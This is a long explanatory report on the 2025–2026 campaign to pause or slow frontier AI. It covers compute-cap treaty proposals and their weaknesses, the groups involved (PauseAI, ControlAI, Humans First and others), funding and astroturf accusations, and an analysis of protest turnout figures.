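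Companies would then have to report what their chips are doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has the best-developed scheme for this, though it is meant for a different limit. Dean and Larsen want companies to use a smaller share of their computing power to make AI more capable (20% rather than 66% in their example) and a larger share to serve customers. Each company would log the chip-hours, purpose, model and data for every job. A cap on training could use the same records.

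The records need checking because the same chips can be used to serve customers one day and train a model the next. Scher says one of the main problems for a treaty is telling harmless AI work from dangerous work. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not work against a company determined to cheat, but think further audits could reduce the error to about 6%. PauseAI also proposes rewarding whistleblowers and scrutinising companies' finances.

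Penalties are simplest inside one country. The Sanders–Casar bill provides for up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolving the company. A government that breaks a treaty is much harder to punish. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky argued that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Few others who want a treaty say this openly, but any treaty needs some way to deal with a powerful country that ignores it.

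The demands are weakest on how to decide when to lift the cap, because none specifies how many scientists make a consensus or what would count as a guarantee of safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, partly avoids the problem by making the threshold a trigger for audits. A company could train above it unless a network of government AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable and ordered a pause. This would be easier to negotiate than a ban, but regulators would have to show why a training run should stop, rather than the company having to show that it was safe.

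### Falling compute needs

A threshold becomes less effective as companies learn to train equally good models with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continued, the number of operations needed to train the model in the example would fall as follows.

| Years later | Operations for the same capability | H100 chips needed for 100 days |
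|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |

It would fall under PauseAI's limit after about 15 months. A fixed cap would therefore slow progress but not stop it. *Is Pausing AI Possible?*, an online discussion, includes a guess that a strictly enforced threshold would slow AI development by a factor of two to four. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation behind the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Multiplied by a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, that makes about 27-fold growth a year. With only the efficiency gain left, companies would need about 22 months to advance as far as they used to in 12, which is close to the lower figure in the guess. The slowdown would be greater if they could no longer run the large experiments where they discover some of their better methods.

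The sixfold rate may also be out of date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used figures OpenAI had published on 13 of its models and found that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The faster fall could be due partly to larger training runs as well as better methods, so it does not give a new figure for efficiency.

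Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, then disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of them had set new performance records. A cap of 10²⁶ operations, which sounded strict a few years ago, would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

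The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the cap, as the open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* proposes. To hold capability level, the cap would have to fall as fast as efficiency rises. After three years, inspectors would be looking for clusters of 130 chips, which a university or a small company can afford. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, has objected to a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the debate over federal safety rules. He argues in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) that it would burden smaller developers and help the richest labs, since leading models take about 100 times as many operations. Kaplan's figures cast doubt on the factor of 100, at least for most Claude models, but they strengthen the worry about small developers, because an effective limit has to cover more of them as the computation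 needed for a dangerous model falls.

PauseAI thinks a few thousand dollars, or even a home computer, might one day be enough to train a superintelligence. It suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training methods and limiting improvements to chips, and says governments could suppress the methods the way they suppress illegal pornography. That would intrude on science much more than a cap on a few giant training runs, and the campaign would probably lose the support of some researchers who have signed its letters.

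### What a limit on training leaves out

Under a cap on new training runs, companies could still sell existing models and make them more useful. Tan, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that PauseAI's plan dates from a time when progress came from larger training runs. Companies increasingly get better results by letting a model do more computation on each problem while people are using it, which a pause on training would not prevent. PauseAI's demand that an agency approve releases would help a little, because the agency could refuse a product that used an old model in a dangerous new way.

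The effect of a pause also depends on which kinds of training it covers. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever works. This second stage can add to a model's capability. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by Radar Digital, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capability. A limit on total operations would at least count this later training.

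OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has instead proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and hold each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. A commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks this is better than counting operations because it reflects gains in efficiency. But pretraining loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that companies might respond by doing more of it, creating new risks.

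Companies could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to words containing that letter. An auditor would spot this trick at once but might miss a subtler one.

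Anthropic would rather put outside evaluators inside AI companies and test what models can do, how well they evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI they do. These tests come closer to measuring what safety campaigners fear. But a company can run them only after it has trained at least an early version of a model, and by then someone could steal the model or it could do damage inside the company.

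### Arguments for and against a pause

The main argument for a pause is that companies are making AI more capable faster than anyone is learning to control it. Larsen and colleagues add that the companies' security is too weak and that society is not ready for AI that improves itself. A pause would give control methods, security and society time to catch up. Researchers would still have plenty to study, because they do not fully understand existing models.

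Critics often reply that rival countries would carry on. PauseAI agrees that nobody can expect a country or company to hold back for long while others press ahead, so it wants a treaty that includes every UN member. Getting every country to join would be hard, as India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. But that treaty has survived without them, and an AI treaty might work with only the countries that make or own most of the advanced chips. The time needed to negotiate may be a bigger problem. The START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years to negotiate, and any compute threshold that diplomats wrote at the start of such talks would be too outdated to be useful by the end.

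PauseAI also wants the United States, or California alone, to start a pause immediately, arguing that almost all the leading AI companies are there. This would work only until companies elsewhere caught up. The Sanders–Casar bill would make export controls and international agreements part of American policy so that a pause would work for longer.

People have worried more about secret training since Kaplan's disclosure. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for treaties that rely on monitoring computation, because clusters too small for inspectors to watch may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. Kaplan was describing most Claude models, and the strongest may have taken more. A third user concluded that a pause could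 still work but would not last as long. That seems about right, because if the computation needed to train a given model falls sixfold a year, inspectors who can find any cluster of 800 chips could prevent secret training of a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations for roughly two years. They could prevent it for longer if the model needed more computation.

Ending a pause carries its own danger, because researchers would keep finding better methods that nobody could use at full scale, and companies could rush to apply them all once the limit was lifted. After a one-year pause at the sixfold rate, the first new training run on the old hardware would be equivalent to six of the earlier ones. To reduce this danger, Larsen and colleagues would also limit research into more efficient training. They point out that a rush at the end makes a pause harmful only if it does more damage than the delay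 prevented. Governments could lift the limit gradually, or keep it. The objection was stronger against the six-month pause proposed in 2023, which had a fixed end date, than it is against a ban with no end date.

A six-month pause would have delayed new medicines and other benefits of AI by about six months, whereas a ban that waits for scientific consensus might delay them for decades. Campaigners reply that most of what people want from AI does not require superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the October statement, said there was "simply no need" to reach for it, and PauseAI exempts narrow systems such as those that help to diagnose cancer. This argument holds for the October statement, which leaves ordinary AI tools alone. It is less convincing for PauseAI's limit, because general models well beyond GPT-4 now do useful scientific work, and a pause at that level would forbid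 training their successors.

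## Which groups campaign to slow AI, and who pays for them?

The demands for a pause, a freeze or a ban mostly come from small organisations, nearly all of which started after ChatGPT came out. These are the main ones that try to win over the public or politicians:

| Group | Started | Main demand | Where it looks for support |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Utrecht, May 2023 | A treaty to pause the most advanced general AI | Volunteers in more than 15 countries |
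| ControlAI | London, 2023 | A ban on developing superintelligence | Politicians, whom its staff brief |
| Stop AI | Oakland, California, 2024 | A ban on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a person can | Activists willing to risk arrest |
| Pull the Plug | Britain, late 2025 | Legally binding citizens' assemblies on how AI develops | People worried about present harms |
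| Humans First | California, January 2026 | Government approval of the most powerful models before release | Conservatives and opponents of data centres |
| Humans in Control | United States, January 2026 | An international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control | Volunteers in states that vote early in presidential primaries |
| Stop the AI Race | San Francisco, 2026 | A promise from each company to pause if the others do | People who will protest at AI companies' offices |
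| Irreplaceable | United States, August 2026 | "A say", "a stake" and "a slowdown" | Workers, parents, nurses and churchgoers |

### PauseAI and its branches

Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, put his job as a chief executive on hold in 2023 to found PauseAI, which began as a Discord server. The first members, most of them new to campaigning, held weekly calls, handed out flyers and contacted politicians. About twenty people shared the leadership, and different ones turned up to each meeting. In December 2025 a small paid team began to replace these leaders. Its head is Maxime Fournes, a former machine-learning specialist who had volunteered full time for PauseAI for two years, mostly building up the French chapter.

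PauseAI is now a federation whose national chapters run their own campaigns and are supposed to raise their own money. They must accept the same charter, code of conduct and public positions, and the central organisation can revoke their right to use the name. In mid-2026 PauseAI said that about 200 people applied to volunteer each month. The French chapter, the first to support itself, employed its own staff and had more than a hundred paying members, a small number for a country of nearly 70 million people.

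In an appeal for funds, PauseAI said it had done all its work since 2023 on less than $600,000 and would run out of money in October 2026. It said it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million a year to grow as planned. Because it was asking for money, PauseAI had reason to make its reach sound wide and its costs low. It was still operating in November, when it held its rally in London.

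PauseAI UK, which Joseph Miller runs, costs about £100,000 a year. The international organisation paid for all of it until mid-2026. When that support was about to end, Miller's own appeal had raised about £5,000.

PauseAI US shares PauseAI's name but operates independently under its own director, Holly Elmore. It had about 30 local groups by spring 2026, up from five in 2025, according to the Miami Herald's *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*. Jack Gardner, a rock bassist, and his wife Cathryn, a school band teacher, started the Boise, Idaho, group after he discovered that AI had made songs with copyrighted music. They had found 10 volunteers and collected 500 signatures.

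### From volunteers to professional organisers

In 2023 most people who worried about losing control of AI preferred to work behind the scenes, taking jobs at AI companies, in government or at think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this the "inside game". It produced some results, including President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded. Elmore said in 2024 that her group's protests were often very small because people who really understood AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

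ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded in 2023, still puts most of its effort into briefing politicians. PauseAI sees its job as giving those politicians a reason to act. At a conference PauseAI held in the European Parliament in February 2026, the Belgian member Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support.

Other activists thought PauseAI was too polite. PauseAI doesn't let its members break the law, while police have arrested Stop AI members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Small volunteer groups like Stop AI can also be fragile. In late 2025 one of its leaders accused a co-founder, Sam Kirchner, of punching him in a dispute about the organisation. The group expelled Kirchner. When he disappeared a few days later, it warned OpenAI and the police that he might be violent, but no attack took place.

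The film-maker Michaël Trazzi found PauseAI's brief protests too easy to ignore. He went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, days after another activist, Guido Reichstadter, began one against Anthropic (UnHerd, 2026). Trazzi later organised Stop the AI Race.

Experienced organisers from other causes began joining campaigns to slow AI in late 2025. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug with Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry. Yoder (2026) reported in *Climate activists take on a new foe* that American climate activists were turning to local fights over data centres as climate policy stalled. In early 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought church leaders, union representatives, conservative academics and progressive organisers to a meeting in New Orleans. According to an account from the Institute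 for Family Studies, the hosts worried that the guests would clash.

Humans in Control is the clearest case of safety campaigners handing over to professionals. In an early job advertisement, *Grassroots Engagement Director*, the group sought an experienced organiser to design its whole strategy and perhaps become a co-founder. In August 2026 its founder, Vael Gates, handed the top job to Jon Warnow, who had co-founded the climate group 350.org and worked on presidential campaigns. The group said it made the change because Warnow was better at building and running a grassroots organisation. Its paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams. The group admits it is too early to tell whether those teams will last without close help from staff.

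Both Humans in Control and Irreplaceable are organising around the American presidential election of 2028. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* goes year by year:

- in 2026, recruit people who are already angry about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and what AI does to children;
- in 2027, agree on federal demands with unions, churches, and consumer, child-safety and climate groups;
- in 2028, press every candidate to endorse a say, a stake and a slowdown;
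- in 2029, push a new president and Congress to legislate within a hundred days;
- by 1 January 2030, have binding rules in force.

This timetable makes sense for an ordinary political campaign, which needs time to recruit people and an election in which to mobilise them, but it is a strange one for stopping superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said in October 2025 that superintelligence might arrive within one or two years. If he is roughly right, rules that take effect in 2030 would be too late, and the plan would work only against the slower harms that Irreplaceable also campaigns about.

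Some people who share the safety campaigners' fears do not want a mass movement. Anton Leicht, a researcher quoted by Transformer, argued in September 2025 that one would probably be taken over by people with simplistic messages and "muddy the policy conversation". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expected an alliance with broader anti-AI groups to be overwhelmed by passionate people who misunderstood the problem, and gave the argument over data centres' water use as an example. PauseAI keeps control of its name because of this risk. The course of Humans First broadly fits Leicht's prediction, since it began as a project about AI safety but was campaigning mainly against data centres within a few months of its launch.

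### Where the money comes from

The Future of Life Institute has far more money than the protest groups. Five people, including Aguirre, the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, founded it in 2014. Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research in 2015, and it passed $7 million of this to 37 projects in a first round of grants. In 2021 it had an endowment of $665.8 million, more than a thousand times the money PauseAI says it has had since it began. Almost all of the endowment came from a gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network. His gift was far larger than Musk's donations, though Musk's attracted more suspicion. The endowment figure is five years old, and the institute also spends money on research, education and lobbying on nuclear weapons.

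Another large share of the money comes from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. Many adherents came to see AI as a threat to human survival, and a good number of them went to work at the leading AI companies.

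The movement's best-known donor is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who funds the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. By early 2024, Coefficient Giving had given more than $10.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. The Miami Herald reports that Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, have funded some of the established groups that new activists find when they look for help, and that PauseAI US has received some money from effective altruists.

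Very little of this wealth seems to have reached people who organise protests. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for strong safety laws, appealed for money in 2025 and complained that donors worried about AI spent too much on research and not enough on advocacy, a complaint PauseAI also makes.

The newer American groups want a broader base of donors. Irreplaceable calls itself "people-powered" and collects donations through ActBlue, the platform that most Democratic candidates use. Humans in Control asks for small monthly gifts as well as large ones. Neither has yet shown that small donors can pay for a national staff.

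Much larger sums go into elections. Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards, says it has raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). It criticises its opponents for hiding their aims, but Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argues that it is opaque about its own operations.

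American tax law makes some of this funding hard to check. Most American non-profits must file a public yearly return showing their income, spending and larger grants to other organisations, but they can usually withhold their donors' names. Returns for 2026 are not due until May 2027, and groups can get a six-month extension. Humans First, Humans in Control and Irreplaceable all started in 2026, so outsiders must rely on what these groups and their backers choose to disclose.

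### What would prove that a campaign is astroturf

To show that a campaign is astroturf, a critic needs evidence that a sponsor concealed its role and decided what the campaign would say and do. Contracts, payment records, scripts and internal messages would be the best evidence. It would also help to show that supporters were paid, invented or misled about whom they were working for. Having a rich donor doesn't make a campaign astroturf, since most large campaigns have one. Nor does being set up by an existing organisation, if that was done openly, as the founders of Stop Killer Robots did.

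*The Influence Machine* describes a similar case on the other side of the argument. In April 2026, a marketing agency offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI. The non-profit Build American AI supplied sample scripts, one of which ended by praising "Team USA". The agency chose influencers with left-leaning audiences, and those viewers would not learn who had paid for what looked like a personal opinion. Build American AI gets its money from Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI executives and investors.

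The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the same month that safety non-profits had also backed influencers' videos. These videos can be judged by the same test of whether viewers could tell who had paid and whether the influencers were free to say what they thought.

### Humans First

The charge is strongest against Humans First, which owes its existence to the Center for AI Safety. Joe Allen, who covered AI for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, was calling his beliefs "Humans First" by May 2025. That summer, by his account, he began discussing a new group with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the centre. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First in California, and the centre lent it money to get started.

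Humans First opened to the public in March with one coalition for the left and one for the right. Jeremy Ornstein, known for his work in the climate group Sunrise Movement, helped to organise its meeting in a New York church hall. A month later Humans First relaunched as a purely conservative organisation under Amy Kremer. She had organised some of the first protests of the Tea Party, the conservative movement of 2009. She later organised the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but took no part in the attack. Allen quit over the partisan split.

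The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* presents Humans First as a disguised project of left-wing effective altruists. It criticises Zhang and Agarwal for not advertising their jobs at the Center for AI Safety, which it says has received more than $12 million from Moskovitz. The Dossier's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, has an interest in the argument because he is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, and Transformer counts him among the "accelerationists" who want few limits on AI.

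In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that he had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that Humans First was already independent when she joined. The last claim is doubtful. She led the group's right-wing coalition at its public launch, two months after the centre's staff incorporated it, and a former Tea Party organiser says he recommended her to those staff at the start of the year. Her denial about the money may be narrowly accurate, since the loan came from the centre, but she later told Transformer that Humans First had not repaid it and would not say how large it was.

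The critics are right that safety campaigners created Humans First and that it has not been open about their role, but they have not shown that the Center for AI Safety still directs it. Kremer has hired veterans of Trump's campaigns and shifted the group's focus to data centres, which are not the Center's main concern. The Center's policy lead, speaking for himself, said only that Humans First was aligned with the Center's mission.

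The people at Humans First's events do not appear to be hired either. At a protest against a planned data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in July, Transformer found more than 30 local people of varied politics who stayed out in heavy rain and wildfire smoke. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the protest, had already been part of a campaign at borough council meetings. She learned only that day that Kremer had helped organise the 6 January rally. Most of the others knew little about Humans First beyond its name. A strategist at the consultancy Targeted Victory claimed, apparently wrongly, that people in one of the group's protest photographs were AI-generated.

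Some of the other evidence against Humans First is weak. A conservative watchdog found that the group used a progressive fundraising platform, and Berrien, in *Fake MAGA?*, objected that it used a left-wing network to set up its protests. This is awkward for a group that markets itself to Trump supporters, but supplying a group with software or mailing lists is not the same as funding it.

### The wider charge against effective altruism

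Other critics extend the accusation to the whole opposition. When protesters marched outside OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026, Eastman called the panic manufactured. That month, the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini suggests that such attacks are a way to discredit public worry about AI before it leads to legislation.

Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, applies the charge to one person. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction that spread very widely. Goertzel, an AI researcher himself, argues that Coxon belonged to a network of like-minded people before he joined the company, and that the network helped plan the publicity. He also thinks Coxon's fears are sincere. If he is right on both points, Coxon and the network organised publicity for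 a view they really held, as campaigners normally do.

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) instead compares AI safety experts to the people who policed disinformation on social media, and warns that these experts could become unelected overseers of AI companies. That is reasonable to debate, but it concerns experts who test AI models and advise governments, and has little bearing on whether the protests are genuine.

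The largest figure in the dispute comes from the Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's "America First" politics. The Washington Examiner reports that the group put spending by effective altruists at $5.9 billion over six years. But this total includes left-of-centre political causes and grants to non-profits, so it doesn't measure what anyone has spent on slowing AI. PauseAI's entire budget since 2023 equals about 0.01% of it.

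Williams (2026) makes the opposite criticism in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that effective altruists are too close to the industry to oppose it properly. Moskovitz has funded safety groups but has also invested in Anthropic. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was a key figure in the movement's early days, though he now denies any link to it.

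A suspicious reader could combine the two criticisms and say that Anthropic's friends are paying for a public outcry that will bring in rules only rich companies can meet. This would partly explain a campaign for government testing of new models, but not PauseAI's demand, which would stop Anthropic's training runs along with everyone else's.

The conflict of interest that Williams worries about is still a practical problem for campaigners, because many of the people most willing to fund campaigns for a slowdown earn their money from AI. Humans in Control refuses donations from the founders and top executives of frontier AI companies but accepts them from other employees, some of whom own shares that could lose value if a campaign succeeds.

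## What protests have there been, and how large were they?

The first protests against AI development were tiny. When Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in London in May 2023, two or three people stood outside the hall and heckled the audience, according to the website Future Humanism. PauseAI UK held its first protest the same year, outside Google DeepMind's London office. Joseph Miller, now the group's director, recalls in Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) that "there were just the two of us".

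The table lists the main protests against AI development itself. It leaves out demonstrations against data centres and protests by people defending their trades, such as the animators' protest at the Annecy film festival in June 2025. A dash marks missing information.

| Date | Place | Organisers | Demand | Turnout | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | London, outside a talk by Altman | — | — | Two or three | Future Humanism |
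| 2023 | London, Google DeepMind | PauseAI UK | A pause | Two | Miller, who was one of them |
| 30 June 2025 | London, Google DeepMind | PauseAI | That the company keep its promises on assessing new models | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | London, King's Cross | PauseAI UK, Pull The Plug and others | That chief executives publicly support a pause | About 300 at the peak, 500 over the day | Transformer for the peak, Pull The Plug for the day |
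| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco, offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Stop the AI Race | That each company promise to pause if the others do | Nearly 200 | Michaël Trazzi, the organiser |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco, offices of OpenAI and Anthropic | Stop the AI Race | The same promise | — | — |
| 15 or 16 September 2026 | London, Downing Street | PauseAI UK | That companies not develop the next generation of AI | — | — |
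| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco, Dreamforce conference | Stop the AI Race | — | — | — |
| 20 October 2026 | About 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | A freeze on AI development | About two dozen outside OpenAI; no national total | KQED |
| 14 November 2026 | Paris, San Francisco, New York and Washington | Stop the AI Race, with PauseAI's French branch in Paris | A US-Chinese agreement to end the AI arms race | — | — |
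| 21 November 2026 | London, from the BBC to Downing Street | PauseAI UK | A treaty to pause the training of the most advanced models | "Hundreds" or about 1,000 | News reports |
| 5 December 2026 | London, from the BBC to Downing Street | Pull The Plug and Extinction Rebellion | Democratic oversight and regulation of AI | Hundreds | Mills and other reporters |

There were also protests between 2023 and mid-2025. Holly Elmore's American group held them in 2024, though often with very few people. At the London protest in June 2025, about 60 people complained that Google DeepMind had released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without keeping its promise about how it would assess the risks. Their slogan was that AI companies are "less regulated than sandwich shops".

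### Counting the London march of 28 February

Reported sizes for the march on 28 February 2026 differ by a factor of about ten. The lowest is "a couple of hundred". PauseAI (2026) said in a press release that more than 300 people marched. Transformer gave an estimate of 300 at the peak and Pull The Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), written by a volunteer who took part, mentions "thousands".

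Most of these figures are compatible, because some estimate how many people were present at the peak and others estimate how many came over the whole day. If both estimates are right, about 200 of the 500 people were not there at the peak. Some of them probably left early, or came only for the assembly afterwards, where people discussed their fears about AI in small groups. Future Humanism did not make this distinction when it listed about 500 "protesters at the march".

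"Thousands" is almost certainly wrong. PauseAI had an incentive to publish a high number but reported only "more than 300". A march of thousands would also have been much longer. If the marchers filled a road six metres wide and had two square metres each, 300 people would form a column 100 metres long, which would pass a bystander in under two minutes at a slow walk. Two thousand people would stretch for almost 700 metres and take about 11 minutes. The volunteer describes a conversation at the front of the march, where it is hard to tell how far back the crowd extends.

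PauseAI called the protest the largest ever "focused specifically on AI". That claim excludes protests that were also about other issues, such as the Hollywood strikes of 2023, in which far more people took part.

The organisers asked chief executives to support a pause, but many of the marchers had come for other reasons. A picture-book author had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". A musician wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI instead of a ban. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, gave a speech mostly about corporate power. The people Transformer's reporter asked had not been following that week's biggest AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The march evidently attracted people from well outside AI policy circles, so its turnout is a poor measure of support for a pause.

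### Stop the AI Race and its one demand

Three weeks later, Stop the AI Race marched from Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026) quotes Trazzi, the organiser, calling it the biggest AI safety protest in US history, with nearly 200 people. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) gives the same number and says that academics and former employees of AI companies took part. Both probably got the number from Trazzi, so the second report does little to confirm the first. A marcher's account, *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, suggests about 150.

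The group wants the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause the development of frontier models if every other major company credibly does the same. Sloan (2026) writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* of joining the group's second march, on 11 July, because of this demand. Sloan would not have been drawn to a march about the "diffuse concept" that AI is bad.

The promise is meant to address companies' main excuse for not pausing, that a rival would overtake them. A company that makes the promise has to stop only once all its rivals agree to stop too, so it cannot fall behind by going first. Trazzi plans to collect the promises and then work out how to enforce them. According to PauseAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has already said he would support a pause in principle.

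But an executive could easily make this promise without expecting ever to have to keep it, because one refusal anywhere in the world would leave all the other companies free to carry on. Even if everyone agreed, the "credibly" condition would require a way to check that nobody was training a model in secret, which is the hardest part of any pause. The demand is still useful to campaigners, because an executive who says the race forces the company to hurry will find it awkward to refuse.

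### The autumn of 2026

The campaign got much more attention in September 2026. Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic and publicly warned about extinction, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at the company, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A few days later, PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street, the British prime minister's residence, on either Tuesday 15 September, according to Foot, or Wednesday 16 September, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Foot reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign in recent days, a surge Miller described as the moment when "suddenly the message clicks". Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) reports that protesters also gathered on 17 September outside Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference.

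Irreplaceable held its walkout on 20 October across about 50 American cities and college campuses. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, where KQED saw signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". If every rally had been that size, the national total would have been about 1,200, but one rally is too little evidence to estimate the size of the others.

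The marches on 14 November called for a treaty on AI, four days before President Trump was due to travel to China to meet President Xi Jinping. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* announced a route from the US embassy in Paris to the Chinese embassy and on to the Trocadéro. It also listed marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington that day. The Greek broadcaster Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026) covers a protest outside OpenAI, probably the San Francisco march, and quotes a slogan that translates as "in a race towards the cliff, nobody wins".

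A week later, PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters in London to Downing Street. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in a Venezuelan newspaper, put the crowd at about 1,000, most of them young. Mills gives the same figure and says PauseAI described the event as its largest yet. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reported "hundreds". None of the three identifies who counted the crowd. A crowd of 800 or 900 would fit all three reports, as would a smaller one that the organisers had rounded up to 1,000.

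This march had a narrower message than the one in February. One protester compared a worldwide ban on superintelligence to the international ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Protesters carried placards calling AI the stupidest way to die.

Pull The Plug and Extinction Rebellion marched the same route on 5 December, behind giant figures of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug asked for democratic oversight and regulation but did not mention a pause, and invited people to march in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs. Hundreds came, including 35 people who had travelled by coach from north Devon to oppose a data centre near their town, according to Socialist Worker's *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026). Socialist Worker is a far-left party's paper and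 supports such protests, so its modest description of the crowd is fairly credible.

### What the numbers show about growth

London has the best series of figures because PauseAI UK has protested there since 2023. Its crowds grew from two people to about 60 in June 2025, 300 in February 2026 and perhaps 1,000 in November. This is strong evidence of growth, even if the November figure is several hundred too high.

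Miller told Foot that the group had grown along an "exponential curve mimicking the curve of AI". The figures fit this less well:

- From June 2025 to February 2026 the crowd grew fivefold in eight months.
- From February to November 2026 it grew a little more than threefold in almost nine months.
- At the earlier rate, the November march would have drawn about 1,700 people.

The slowdown, which came despite far more news coverage, may not be real, because Pull The Plug helped organise the February march and PauseAI UK ran the November one without it. If many of the February marchers came because of Pull The Plug, PauseAI's own following grew faster than the totals suggest. PauseAI's claim in February that each of its protests is bigger than the last is hard to check, because there is no count for the September protest.

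The American turnout figures are not directly comparable. Nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco on a Saturday in March, and about two dozen gathered there on a Tuesday in October, when many would have had to leave work or class. The two events had different organisers and different demands, and the October rally was one of about 50. The smaller turnout in October therefore may not reflect a drop in support.

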